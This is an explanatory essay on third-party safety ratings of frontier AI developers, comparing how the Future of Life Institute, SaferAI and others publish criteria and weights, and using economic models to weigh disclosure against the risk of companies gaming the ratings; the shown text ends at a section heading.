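# Publishing the criteria behind AI developers' safety ratings: better practice or gaming?

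## What does it mean to publish the criteria behind a safety rating?

A safety rating of an AI developer is a grade or score that an outside body gives a company for how it handles the risks of its own AI systems. The raters cannot fine or license anyone, so they rely on publicity. They publish the grades, and most also publish at least part of the criteria they grade by. A developer that knows the criteria can use them to fix its shortcomings, or just to appear to have fixed them.

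The rated companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

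Non-profits and academics produce most of the ratings of these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. A team from several American universities compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates published safety policies, and a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, built AI Lab Watch.

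The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that its index is meant to create reputational pressure in the other direction by making companies' practices visible and comparable. This can only work if people read the grades and care about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors as its intended readers.

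Evidence that these readers act on ratings is uneven. The press does report them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gave the institute's latest grades, along with an objection from Mistral, a French developer with a failing grade, that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly. Wan and colleagues, who are raters themselves, write that legislators drew on the 2023 first edition of their index for the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the institute's index to customers as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, but this does not show that any buyer has followed the advice. The evidence about staff inside the companies also comes from a rater. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of developers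 was already affecting their internal discussions. Investors are mentioned only as readers the raters hope to reach.

### The parts of a rating

A criterion, which some raters call an indicator, is one practice or disclosure that a rater looks for. An invented example is that outside experts test each model before release. The rater grades a company using evidence, such as a passage in a published document or a letter from the testers. A scoring rule turns the evidence into points, for example full marks for two outside teams with 14 days of access each, half marks for one such team and nothing otherwise. A weight sets how much the criterion counts toward the overall score. The simplest overall score is S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the marks a company earns on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. If outside testing has a weight of 10 in a total of 100, a developer with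 one such team gets 5 for it. The criteria, scoring rules and weights together make up the rubric.

A criterion's wording does little to determine a rating without the scoring rule. The Future of Life Institute uses a real version of the invented criterion. Its reviewers consider who the testers were, how much access they had, and how free they were to choose their methods and publish their findings. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute recorded that the longest continuous access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks, and that the outside tests ended only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly within the company. Meta's outside tests ended before its broad internal deployment. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside tests. OpenAI and Meta would both satisfy "before release", although only Meta's model had a completed outside check before the company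 took on the risks of broad internal use.

The weights given to the criteria matter as much. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and lists the absence of weights among its limitations. Two of the criteria are credibility (whether the policy would work if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it would still work if something unexpected happened). A policy with an F on both and an A on the other five would deserve no praise, but an unweighted average would put it between a B and a C.

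The Future of Life Institute groups related indicators into six domains and lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts within its domain. It then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and averages the six results. If every reviewer counted the six indicators in the risk assessment domain equally, a developer that rose from F to A on outside testing alone would gain 0.67 grade points in that domain and 0.11 overall, on a scale where an A is worth 4. By comparison, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2026 edition is 0.38.

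Much of the evidence comes from documents that developers write about themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically describes the dangers the company worries about (such as help with biological weapons), the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability, the safeguards required if one is found, and who ensures the company follows the policy. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of such documents, a wider group of companies promised to publish their own at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

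In a system card, the developer describes what a particular model can do, its limits and how the company tested it. The California law requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part, and the developer may do this in the system card. For the invented criterion, the developer would promise outside testing in its framework and claim in the system card that the testing took place. Both are self-reported evidence unless the rater checks them independently. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

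### How much a rater can reveal

Criteria disclosure means publishing some or all of the rubric, as distinct from publishing the scores. The table shows what a developer could learn about the invented criterion at each level of disclosure.

| What the rater publishes | What a developer learns about outside testing |
|---|---|
| Scores only | It has a C. Whether outside testing played any part is a guess. |
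| Names of domains | "Risk assessment" counts, so outside testing probably does. |
| List of criteria | Outside testing before release counts. How much testing, and by whom, stays open. |
| Checklists and weights | Testers need independence, enough time and deep access. The criterion carries 10 points of 100. |
| Exact tests and pass marks | Two teams with 14 days each earn 10 points and one such team earns 5. The rater will ask the teams to confirm the dates. A team with 13 days does not count. |
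| Evidence and reasoning for each company | Which passages the rater read, which rival got all 10 points, and why. |

A rater need not take these steps in order. The Future of Life Institute, for example, publishes pages of evidence about each company without fixing the weights.

Each step helps different people. A newspaper reader who wants to know roughly what a C refers to needs only the names of the domains. A safety team inside a company can take a list of criteria to its managers. With pass marks, a developer knows exactly what to do, but also where it may stop. If the pass mark for outside testing is 14 days, a company that had planned three weeks has a reason to cut back. Evidence and reasoning allow outsiders to dispute the rater's judgement, but they also show every other developer which phrases have earned points before. Wan and colleagues give notes on what would satisfy each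 indicator and an example of a satisfactory disclosure, which is help that an honest company needs but a dishonest one could copy.

The rater also chooses when to publish the rubric. If it does so before the assessment, a developer can still hire testers or rewrite its system card in time to affect its grade. A rubric published only afterwards can explain the grade, but the developer can no longer change it.

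The other choice is whether to keep the rubric fixed between editions, and a fixed rubric partly undoes the first choice. Of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition, 35 came from the previous one, so a developer could have treated the old report as advance notice of the new. However, a fixed rubric is needed to compare scores from year to year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. For 2025, Wan and colleagues revised the indicators substantially and added companies, and the average fell to about 41. They read this as a decline in transparency, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they once disclosed. But the indicators and the group of companies had both changed, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

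### Three ways to earn the same points

In a hypothetical case, a rater publishes the criterion for outside testing, and three developers that had no points for it all get full marks a year later.

The first company had never given outsiders access to an unreleased model. It now hires two independent teams, gives them the access they ask for, and fixes the problems they find before release. This is a real improvement, and it reduces the risk if the testers are competent.

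Another company had been paying two such teams for years without mentioning it, and now documents the practice in a paragraph of its system card. Its score goes up, but the risk stays the same because neither the model nor its testing has changed. The company hasn't deceived anyone, since the paragraph is true and the old score was too low because the rater lacked a fact. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that a rater who depends on public information struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. However, somebody who sees the higher score may wrongly conclude that the company has become safer.

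This response is common enough to show up in the data. In 2024 the team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports. Wan and colleagues count new public information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. Several companies, for instance, gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create their training data, which was presumably already the case. Such points are fully earned in that index, because Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to get developers to share more information, and a new disclosure does that. The gain is ambiguous only when readers take the score for a measure of safety.

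The last of the three companies invites two outside teams for the required 14 days, gives them a version of the model too restricted to reveal much, ignores their report, and writes that independent experts tested the model before release. This is gaming, which means raising a score by means that do not bring the improvement the score stands for. Specifically, it is cosmetic compliance, the form of gaming in which a document or claim meets a criterion while the practice behind it is absent or ineffective. Every word of the claim may be accurate, and all three companies' system cards could contain the same sentence, so an outside reader could not use it to tell them apart. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which makes an outright lie riskier than before, but a weak practice described in generous terms is harder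 to prosecute.

### What to fix, or what to feign

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits this wording to a 1984 work of his. The law predicts that outside testing will be weaker evidence of a developer's care once every developer knows that such testing earns points.

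*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* argues that poor grades may push companies to improve their policies because they want to look responsible, and that a desire to be the best may then set off a "race to the top", especially if the grades are public and people regard the grading as legitimate. Publishing the rubric shows companies what they need to improve to get a better grade. It also lets people see how a grade was reached, without which they can hardly regard it as legitimate. This matters with a rater like the Future of Life Institute, which, as Axios points out, has long campaigned on AI risk and chose reviewers who share its concerns, because a secret rubric would shield any bias from criticism.

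Sceptics expect gaming because describing safety work is easier than doing it. Serious outside testing takes weeks, may delay a release and may turn up something embarrassing, whereas a paragraph about outside testing takes an afternoon. If the rater reads only the paragraph, a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to write it and skip the testing. The same rubric paper warns of "safety washing", in which companies claim that their policies are better than they are, and notes that the public may struggle to detect this without third-party verification. On this view, a detailed rubric mainly makes it easier for companies to imitate good practice convincingly.

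Both sides can accept that developers respond to the criteria. They disagree about how much easier it is to feign a practice than to adopt it, and how likely a rater is to notice. Economists' formal models of disclosure depend on the same two quantities. Both sides can also be right. Suppose that two of ten developers have serious outside testing before the rubric appears, and that afterwards four more adopt it while three feign it. Nine now earn the points, but three of them don't deserve them, so the score has become a worse guide to any single company, even though four more companies are having their models properly tested.

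## How much of their criteria do the raters of AI developers publish?

All the raters publish their criteria, but some reveal more than others about how they turn evidence into scores. SaferAI attaches a weight to each of 65 criteria and explains every score in writing, so a developer can estimate, to about a tenth of a percentage point, how much a new commitment in its safety framework would raise its score. Nobody can make the same estimate for the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute leaves most of the weighting to its reviewers.

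### Letter grades from a panel of experts

The Summer 2026 edition of the index came out in July and is the fourth since November 2024. In April the Future of Life Institute emailed companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Its staff also collected company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June. They arranged the evidence in one grading sheet per domain and gave the sheets to seven outside reviewers, most of them academics.

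Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field, giving each company one letter per domain and no grades for individual indicators. OpenAI can see that it has a C+ for risk assessment, but not how much outside testing or its rewards for people who report flaws contributed to that grade. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or whether some gave an A and others an F.

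Raising the grade in one domain by a third of a letter, such as from a B to a B+, adds about 0.05 to the overall score. xAI's 0.65, which counts as an F, is also about 0.05 below a D−. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the accompanying text because it is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

The institute publishes its evidence on each company, the definition of each indicator and the reason for including it, and the survey with the companies' answers. It also lists related legal duties, such as those in California's law, but tells its reviewers not to treat these as an official rubric. The reviewers also have grading scales, which set absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other.

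A company can infer some of the weights from the list of indicators. The six domains count equally, although one has ten indicators and three have four. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each one counts for 4.2% of the overall grade in a domain of four and 1.7% in the domain of ten. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how open a company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated whistleblowers. With equal weights, these three would make up an eighth of the overall grade. But a reviewer may well give more weight to the fourth indicator, the company's legal structure, and the company has no way to find out.

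The list also shows outsiders what the institute values. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A critic may think neither belongs in a safety rating.

On its website, the Future of Life Institute also gives each company recommendations, which it presents as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". It recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, and that Google DeepMind establish an executive risk officer. The institute doesn't say how much either change would raise the company's grade.

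### Weights and a reason for every score

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies only on their safety frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had covered all public documents. The group narrowed the scope partly because companies that publish a lot would otherwise have an advantage, and partly because a research paper may describe a practice that the company has since dropped.

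The 65 criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which covers how the company finds out what could go wrong
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk
- risk treatment, which covers its safeguards
- risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decisions

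Each criterion comes with a checklist, and the scorer chooses one of seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and the higher levels are 75%, 90% and 100%. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" doing so. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, and then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

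Stelling and colleagues rate twelve companies on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. For each score, they publish the relevant quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. This material comes to more than 100,000 words.

This lets readers check the rater. SaferAI helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, which then came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can look up what G42 wrote and decide whether it deserved its score. The detail also exposes inconsistencies. The paper's summary table puts OpenAI ahead of Meta on risk analysis and evaluation, 28% to 27%, but the detailed table puts Meta ahead, 30% to 25%. Most totals differ by a point or less between the two tables.

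Companies can use the same detail to copy each other. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 51% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best commitment in any of the twelve frameworks.

### From 0% to 50% on one criterion

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether a company has stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The checklist requires a clear and explicit statement that covers each type of risk, though the same limit may apply to all of them. The statement can describe a scenario instead of giving numbers. The checklist's suggested measures are economic damage for cyber risks and deaths for chemical and biological ones. No company scored 0%, and the published scores show what the higher levels look like in practice.

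| Score | What the framework contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of how much risk is acceptable | None of the twelve |
| 10% | Thresholds that correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition of those terms | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Dangerous capabilities that imply a limit, without a statement of the limit itself | Amazon |
| 50% | A limit for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control | xAI |
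| 75% | A description of the catastrophic outcomes to prevent, for each type of risk | Meta |

Amazon's framework describes, for example, a model that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a biological weapon. A reader can infer that Amazon considers this unacceptable, but the company never says how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues advise Amazon to set a maximum for each type of risk, preferably in terms of probability and severity, and to keep this limit separate from the description of what a model can do.

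A company whose framework said nothing on the subject could probably raise its score to 50% by adding one sentence, such as "We will not accept a risk that misuse of our models causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage." This sentence resembles xAI's text and, like it, doesn't cover harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. Adding a limit for that case might raise the score to Meta's level.

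The published weights show how much the sentence affects the overall score. The criterion makes up a third of a group that counts for 80% of a section, the section counts for 35% of its dimension, and the dimension counts for 25% of the total, so the criterion accounts for 2.3% of the overall score. Raising the score on that criterion from 0% to 50% adds about 1.2 percentage points to the total.

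Two neighbouring criteria of equal weight require probabilities. SaferAI's glossary gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies scores above 10% on either criterion, and all score 0% on the stricter one. Full marks on all three criteria would be worth 7 points, while the median company has only 18. SaferAI grades only the text, so a company could earn these points without being able to tell when its models exceed the limit.

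Even with this much detail, a developer can't be certain of its score in advance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about a passage. The reasons given for past scores help a developer guess where the line falls.

### Yes or no, and a rubric without a rating

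The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less room for such disagreement. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. A company that discloses nearly everything an indicator requires gets zero for it, the same as one that discloses nothing. Because all indicators count equally, a company that only wants a higher score has no reason to start with the most important disclosures.

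The team sends companies their scores before publication, and the companies can contest them. This lets the team correct mistakes where it has overlooked a document, and lets companies see how it interprets an indicator while they can still dispute it. The Future of Life Institute hears from companies earlier, through its survey, before the reviewers have graded anything.

The 2024 grading rubric for safety frameworks, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is a proposal for others to use, and its authors did not grade any company with it. It divides its seven criteria into 21 indicators and suggests that graders apply them through surveys, structured rounds of expert discussion or audits. A developer can learn what the authors consider a good framework, but has no example of one that earned an A. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as robustness don't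 specify which practices would satisfy them, and they wrote their own checklists partly to specify those practices.

AI Lab Watch graded companies on more than their frameworks and gave each company a percentage. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover the models and policies of the past year. The institute's index uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' technical safety research.

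### Why the rankings disagree

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher, giving it 2.01 to Meta's 1.32 on a four-point scale.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks. In its framework, Meta describes step by step how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, and promises to watch for new risks after release. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, which rewards such descriptions, while Google DeepMind scored 13%. Google DeepMind also lost points for hedged wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also give credit for safety research and system cards, but SaferAI does not.

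Raters can give the same topic very different weights. Whistleblowing might account for an eighth of the institute's grade, but SaferAI covers it under a criterion on "speak-up culture" that makes up 0.8% of the total. Meta scored 0% on that criterion and lost less than a point. In the institute's index, reviewers marked Meta down on governance because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

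Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is also fragile. If Google DeepMind had stated its risk tolerance as clearly as Meta did, it would have gained 1.5 points, enough to draw level or move slightly ahead. The order of two companies so close together therefore means little.

Raters that use the same criteria can still disagree. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI had rated Meta higher. Different judges and weights may explain this, but the two groups may also have read different texts, because both companies had revised their frameworks by the time of the institute's Summer 2026 edition. SaferAI's paper is out of date for Anthropic too, because it covers version 2.2 of the company's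 policy and Anthropic issued version 3 in February 2026. The institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The raters agree more about the top of the ranking, where both SaferAI's paper and the institute's index put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Further down, a company's place depends heavily on what the rater chose to count, and sometimes on whether the rater covers the company at all. Z.ai came fifth in the institute's index, but SaferAI's paper leaves it out because it had no published framework.

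### What discretion buys and costs

Suppose a company has neither a board committee that oversees risk nor an executive risk officer, and can afford to set up only one this year. Under SaferAI's weights, a full score is worth 2.5 points for the committee and 0.8 for the officer. A company that cares only about its rating will choose the committee, even if a capable officer would do more for safety. Neither has a known point value in the institute's index, so the company would have to ask which one seven experts would find more convincing, which is at least closer to asking which one would work better.

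Discretion also lets reviewers consider things that nobody thought to list. Four companies in the institute's index have no published safety framework, and a strict checklist for frameworks would have given all four no credit. The reviewers gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F in that domain, but gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, partly because these two have dedicated safety teams.

However, reviewers with this much freedom may apply a criterion unevenly. The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator for military use of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, its reviewers explicitly weighed this indicator only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also abandoned earlier bans on military use. The reviewers also differed on how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were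 no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. The institute concedes a tension between letting experts set the weights and keeping the grades consistent.

A developer that wants to improve also gets less help. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Summer 2026 edition. The institute praises Meta's more detailed framework and its rewards for reporting flaws, but Meta can't tell how much either contributed to the rise.

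Unfixed weights probably give only modest protection against gaming. They make it harder for a company to tell which points take the least effort to earn. But the indicators are public, nearly all of them are carried over from the previous edition, and the panel has hardly changed. A company willing to write something plausible under every heading doesn't need to know the weights. Experts may be more likely to spot a weak claim than someone scoring from a checklist, but only if the evidence they have shows the weakness.

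The table compares the three ratings with GovAI's rubric, and leaves out AI Lab Watch because it is no longer maintained.

| Rating or rubric | How it scores | Weights | What a company can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Reviewers give a letter for each of six domains, guided by 37 indicators | Equal between domains, up to each reviewer within them | Definitions, evidence on each company and general recommendations, but no grade for any single indicator |
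| SaferAI, as described by Stelling and colleagues | Researchers give 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria | Fixed and published for every criterion | Checklists, and a score with quotations, reasons and advice for each criterion |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers answer yes or no on each of 100 indicators | One point each | What satisfies each indicator, an example of a good disclosure, and scores it can contest before publication |
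| GovAI's grading rubric | Graders would give A to F on seven criteria | None | What a good framework should contain, but no graded examples |

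## When does theory say a rater should reveal its criteria?

Whether a rater should reveal its criteria depends mainly on how much a developer values a good score compared with what the practices it rewards cost. If the score is worth little to the developer, the rater should announce exactly what it will check, because a developer that has to guess won't adopt the practices. If the score is worth a lot, the rater can get the developer to do more by publishing the whole list of practices without saying which ones it will check. Neither policy works if the practices are easy to fake.

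Economists and computer scientists developed the models behind these conclusions with teachers, building contractors and loan applicants in mind. The models can show which conditions matter for AI ratings, but not whether AI developers meet them.

### Three checks and ten practices

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests with the policing of speed limits. If police with only a few patrol cars announce where the cars are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time they save by speeding. Lazear argues that incentives need to focus on a few things when people find the desired behaviour hard. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test requires. They may ignore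 everything else, but without the announcement they might have learned nothing.

A rater with limited staff has the same problem. Suppose ten safety practices matter, each costs a developer $2 million, and the rater can check only three. Each practice the rater finds in place is worth $5 million to the developer in reputation. If the rater announces which three it will check, the developer adopts all three, for a net gain of $3 million each, but has no reason to adopt the other seven.

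Now suppose the rater publishes the list of ten and later picks three at random to check. Each practice has a 30% chance of being checked, so with a reward of 5, adopting it earns 1.5 on average. That is less than the cost of 2, so the developer adopts none. If the reward is 10, a practice earns 3 on average and the developer adopts all ten. The developer switches at a reward of about 6.67, where 30% of the reward equals the cost.

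In general, suppose a rater checks k practices from a public list of n, and each practice costs the developer c and earns R if the rater finds it. The developer then adopts the whole list when R × k/n > c. The rater can meet this condition by checking more practices. With ten practices and a reward of 5, checking five instead of three raises the average return per practice from 1.5 to 2.5, which is enough for the developer to adopt all ten.

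The rater can also shorten the list. If it says that its three checks will come from a list of seven practices, the expected reward for each practice is 5 × 3/7, or about 2.14, and the developer adopts all seven. With eight on the list, the expected reward falls to 1.88 and the developer adopts none. So even when the reward is too low to get the full list adopted, the rater can get more practices adopted by shortening the list than by announcing its three checks.

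| What the developer knows | Practices adopted at a reward of 5 | Practices adopted at a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which three practices the rater will check | 3 | 3 |
| That the three will come from a list of seven | 7 | 7 |
| That the three will come from the list of ten | 0 | 10 |
| That ten practices count, somewhere among 40 plausible ones | 0 | 0 |

### A secret sample and a secret standard

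In the last row of the table, the rater doesn't publish its list at all. The developer can think of 40 practices that might count, but only ten do. Even at a reward of 10, adopting one of the 40 earns just 0.75 on average, and adopting all of them would cost 80 and earn 30. The reward would have to exceed 26.67 before the developer adopted any practices, whereas a reward of 10 was enough for all ten when the list was public.

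A rater can therefore keep either its sample or its standard secret. With a secret sample, the developer knows what good practice is but not which parts of it the rater will check, so it can't tell what it can safely neglect. With a secret standard, the developer doesn't know what the rater counts as good practice, and may spend money on something that doesn't count. At a reward of 10 in the example, the developer adopts more practices under a secret sample than under full disclosure, and none under a secret standard. At a reward above 26.67, it would adopt all ten under a secret standard too, but would also have to pay for 30 practices that don't count.

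Advocates of secrecy usually have in mind a test where candidates know everything that could be covered but not which parts will be. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. They also cite Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who in 2004 recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals and compared it to an unseen exam.

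The current raters of AI developers publish their criteria and then score companies on all of them. SaferAI, for example, scores every company on all 65 of its criteria, which is feasible because it only reads documents. If raters began checking what companies actually do, they would face a choice of what to sample, since properly examining one practice might take weeks.

### The cost of making people guess

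A secret standard also tends to become known. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that people can work out a rule from the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of Schufa, a credit-scoring company.

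*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people have only partly worked out the rule used to judge them. In its model, a bank approves or rejects loan applicants, who can spend money or effort to make their applications look stronger. The bank expects this and sets a stricter rule. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

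A small error in guessing a secret cut-off can do a lot of damage. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true score of 60 or more. It knows that anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points, so it requires 70. If the cut-off is public, everyone with a true score of at least 60 can reach 70 and get a loan, and nobody below 60 can, so the bank makes no mistakes. But if the cut-off is secret and applicants believe it is 68, those with true scores between 60 and 68 inflate them only to 68, and those between 68 and 70 leave their scores alone. The bank then rejects every good borrower with a true score below 70, because applicants guessed two points too low.

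If applicants guess too high, some give up when they would have succeeded. Among those who believe the cut-off is 75, anyone with a true score below 65 doesn't try because they think they can't reach it. Those at 60 or above would have succeeded if they had tried.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive, meaning that secrecy makes the bank's decisions less accurate, whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the public rule's error rate. These applicants would all get a loan under the public rule but are refused under the secret one. The public rule is wrong about fewer than half of them, so secrecy reverses more correct decisions than wrong ones. When the group is smaller, the price can be negative, which means that secrecy helps the bank.

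They also simulated the process with about 20,000 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few examples, the bank's secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under the public one.

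The same mechanism might apply to AI ratings, although these percentages don't. A rater that expects companies to exaggerate and marks every document down to compensate would be hardest on an honest company that doesn't know which phrases earn points. Companies also have few examples to learn from, because the main ratings cover only nine to twelve developers.

Ghalme and colleagues assume that changing an application to get a better score never makes the applicant more likely to repay, so all effort in their model is gaming. They show that secrecy can make a score less accurate, but not that publishing the rule improves anyone's conduct.

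### Effort moves to what the rater measures

Practices often compete for the same people, so adopting one can affect the others, though the analysis so far has assumed it doesn't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure one task but not another, such as a school that can test basic skills but not curiosity. Rewarding the measured task has a direct benefit, but it may draw effort away from the other.

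If the measurement is free of error, their formula for the best reward on the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from how the worker's costs interact, and is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour is worth 4 on the measured task and 6 on the unmeasured one. If each measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward is 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the result is 4 − 6 = −2, and the employer shouldn't reward the measured task at all.

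The sign changes when the tasks help each other. If each measured hour leads to an extra half hour of unmeasured work, the best reward rises to 4 + 3 = 7. Noisy test results or risk-averse workers reduce the best reward.

Both cases are plausible inside an AI developer. Preparing a model for outside testers may produce tools that the company's own safety team uses every day, in which case a criterion on outside testing does more good than the score shows. But if the five engineers who prepare the model also monitor how staff use unreleased models, and no rater checks that monitoring, the criterion may pull them away from more important work.

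Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it may be best to offer no incentive. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and the job is worthless if he takes no care. A bonus for finishing on time makes him put all his effort into speed. With a fixed fee, he divides his time as the homeowner asks. This result assumes that he will willingly do some work without a bonus.

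How much damage a rater can do depends on the same assumption. A published criterion competes for staff time, so it could displace useful safety work that no rater sees. This can't happen at a developer that does such work only when someone is watching. An employer can limit the problem by giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, but a rater can't reorganise a developer's staff this way.

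### Hiding the weights

Ederer and colleagues extend this model to a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier for him, while the employer doesn't. The employer wants balanced effort on the two tasks. If the worker knows the formula, he exploits it by concentrating on the easier task. Even if the employer offers a choice of formulas, it can't get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

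They cite the U.S. News law school ranking as a real case of gaming under a public formula. Perceived quality made up 40% of the score and selectivity 25%. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median admission test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

They examine a remedy in which the rater announces two formulas and tosses a coin to choose between them after the work is done. Suppose a developer can earn ten points by working on cyber risk, ten by working on biological risk, or five on each. One formula gives cyber risk a weight of 80% and biological risk 20%, and the other reverses the weights. A developer that puts everything into cyber risk scores 8 or 2, depending on the coin. One that splits its effort scores 5 either way. The average is the same, so only a developer that dislikes risk has a reason to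 split its effort, and that reason gets stronger as the weights become more unequal.

The coin toss has a cost, because people who dislike risk want compensation for it. Ederer and colleagues show that a public formula is better if any of the following holds:

- the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier
- he doesn't mind risk enough for the coin toss to make him work on both tasks
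- the employer doesn't gain enough from balanced effort

In other cases the coin toss beats every public formula, such as when the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. A little uncertainty about the weights is then enough to make him balance his efforts.

The Future of Life Institute's index resembles this scheme because companies know the indicators but not how the reviewers will weight them. But averaging over several reviewers probably produces nearly equal weights, and equal weights give a company no reason to insure itself against an extreme result. Nobody knows how much AI developers dislike risk in their grades. A rater also pays no wages, so it can't compensate a company for uncertainty, and a company that dislikes uncertainty may stop cooperating, for example by not answering the survey.

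### When faking is cheaper

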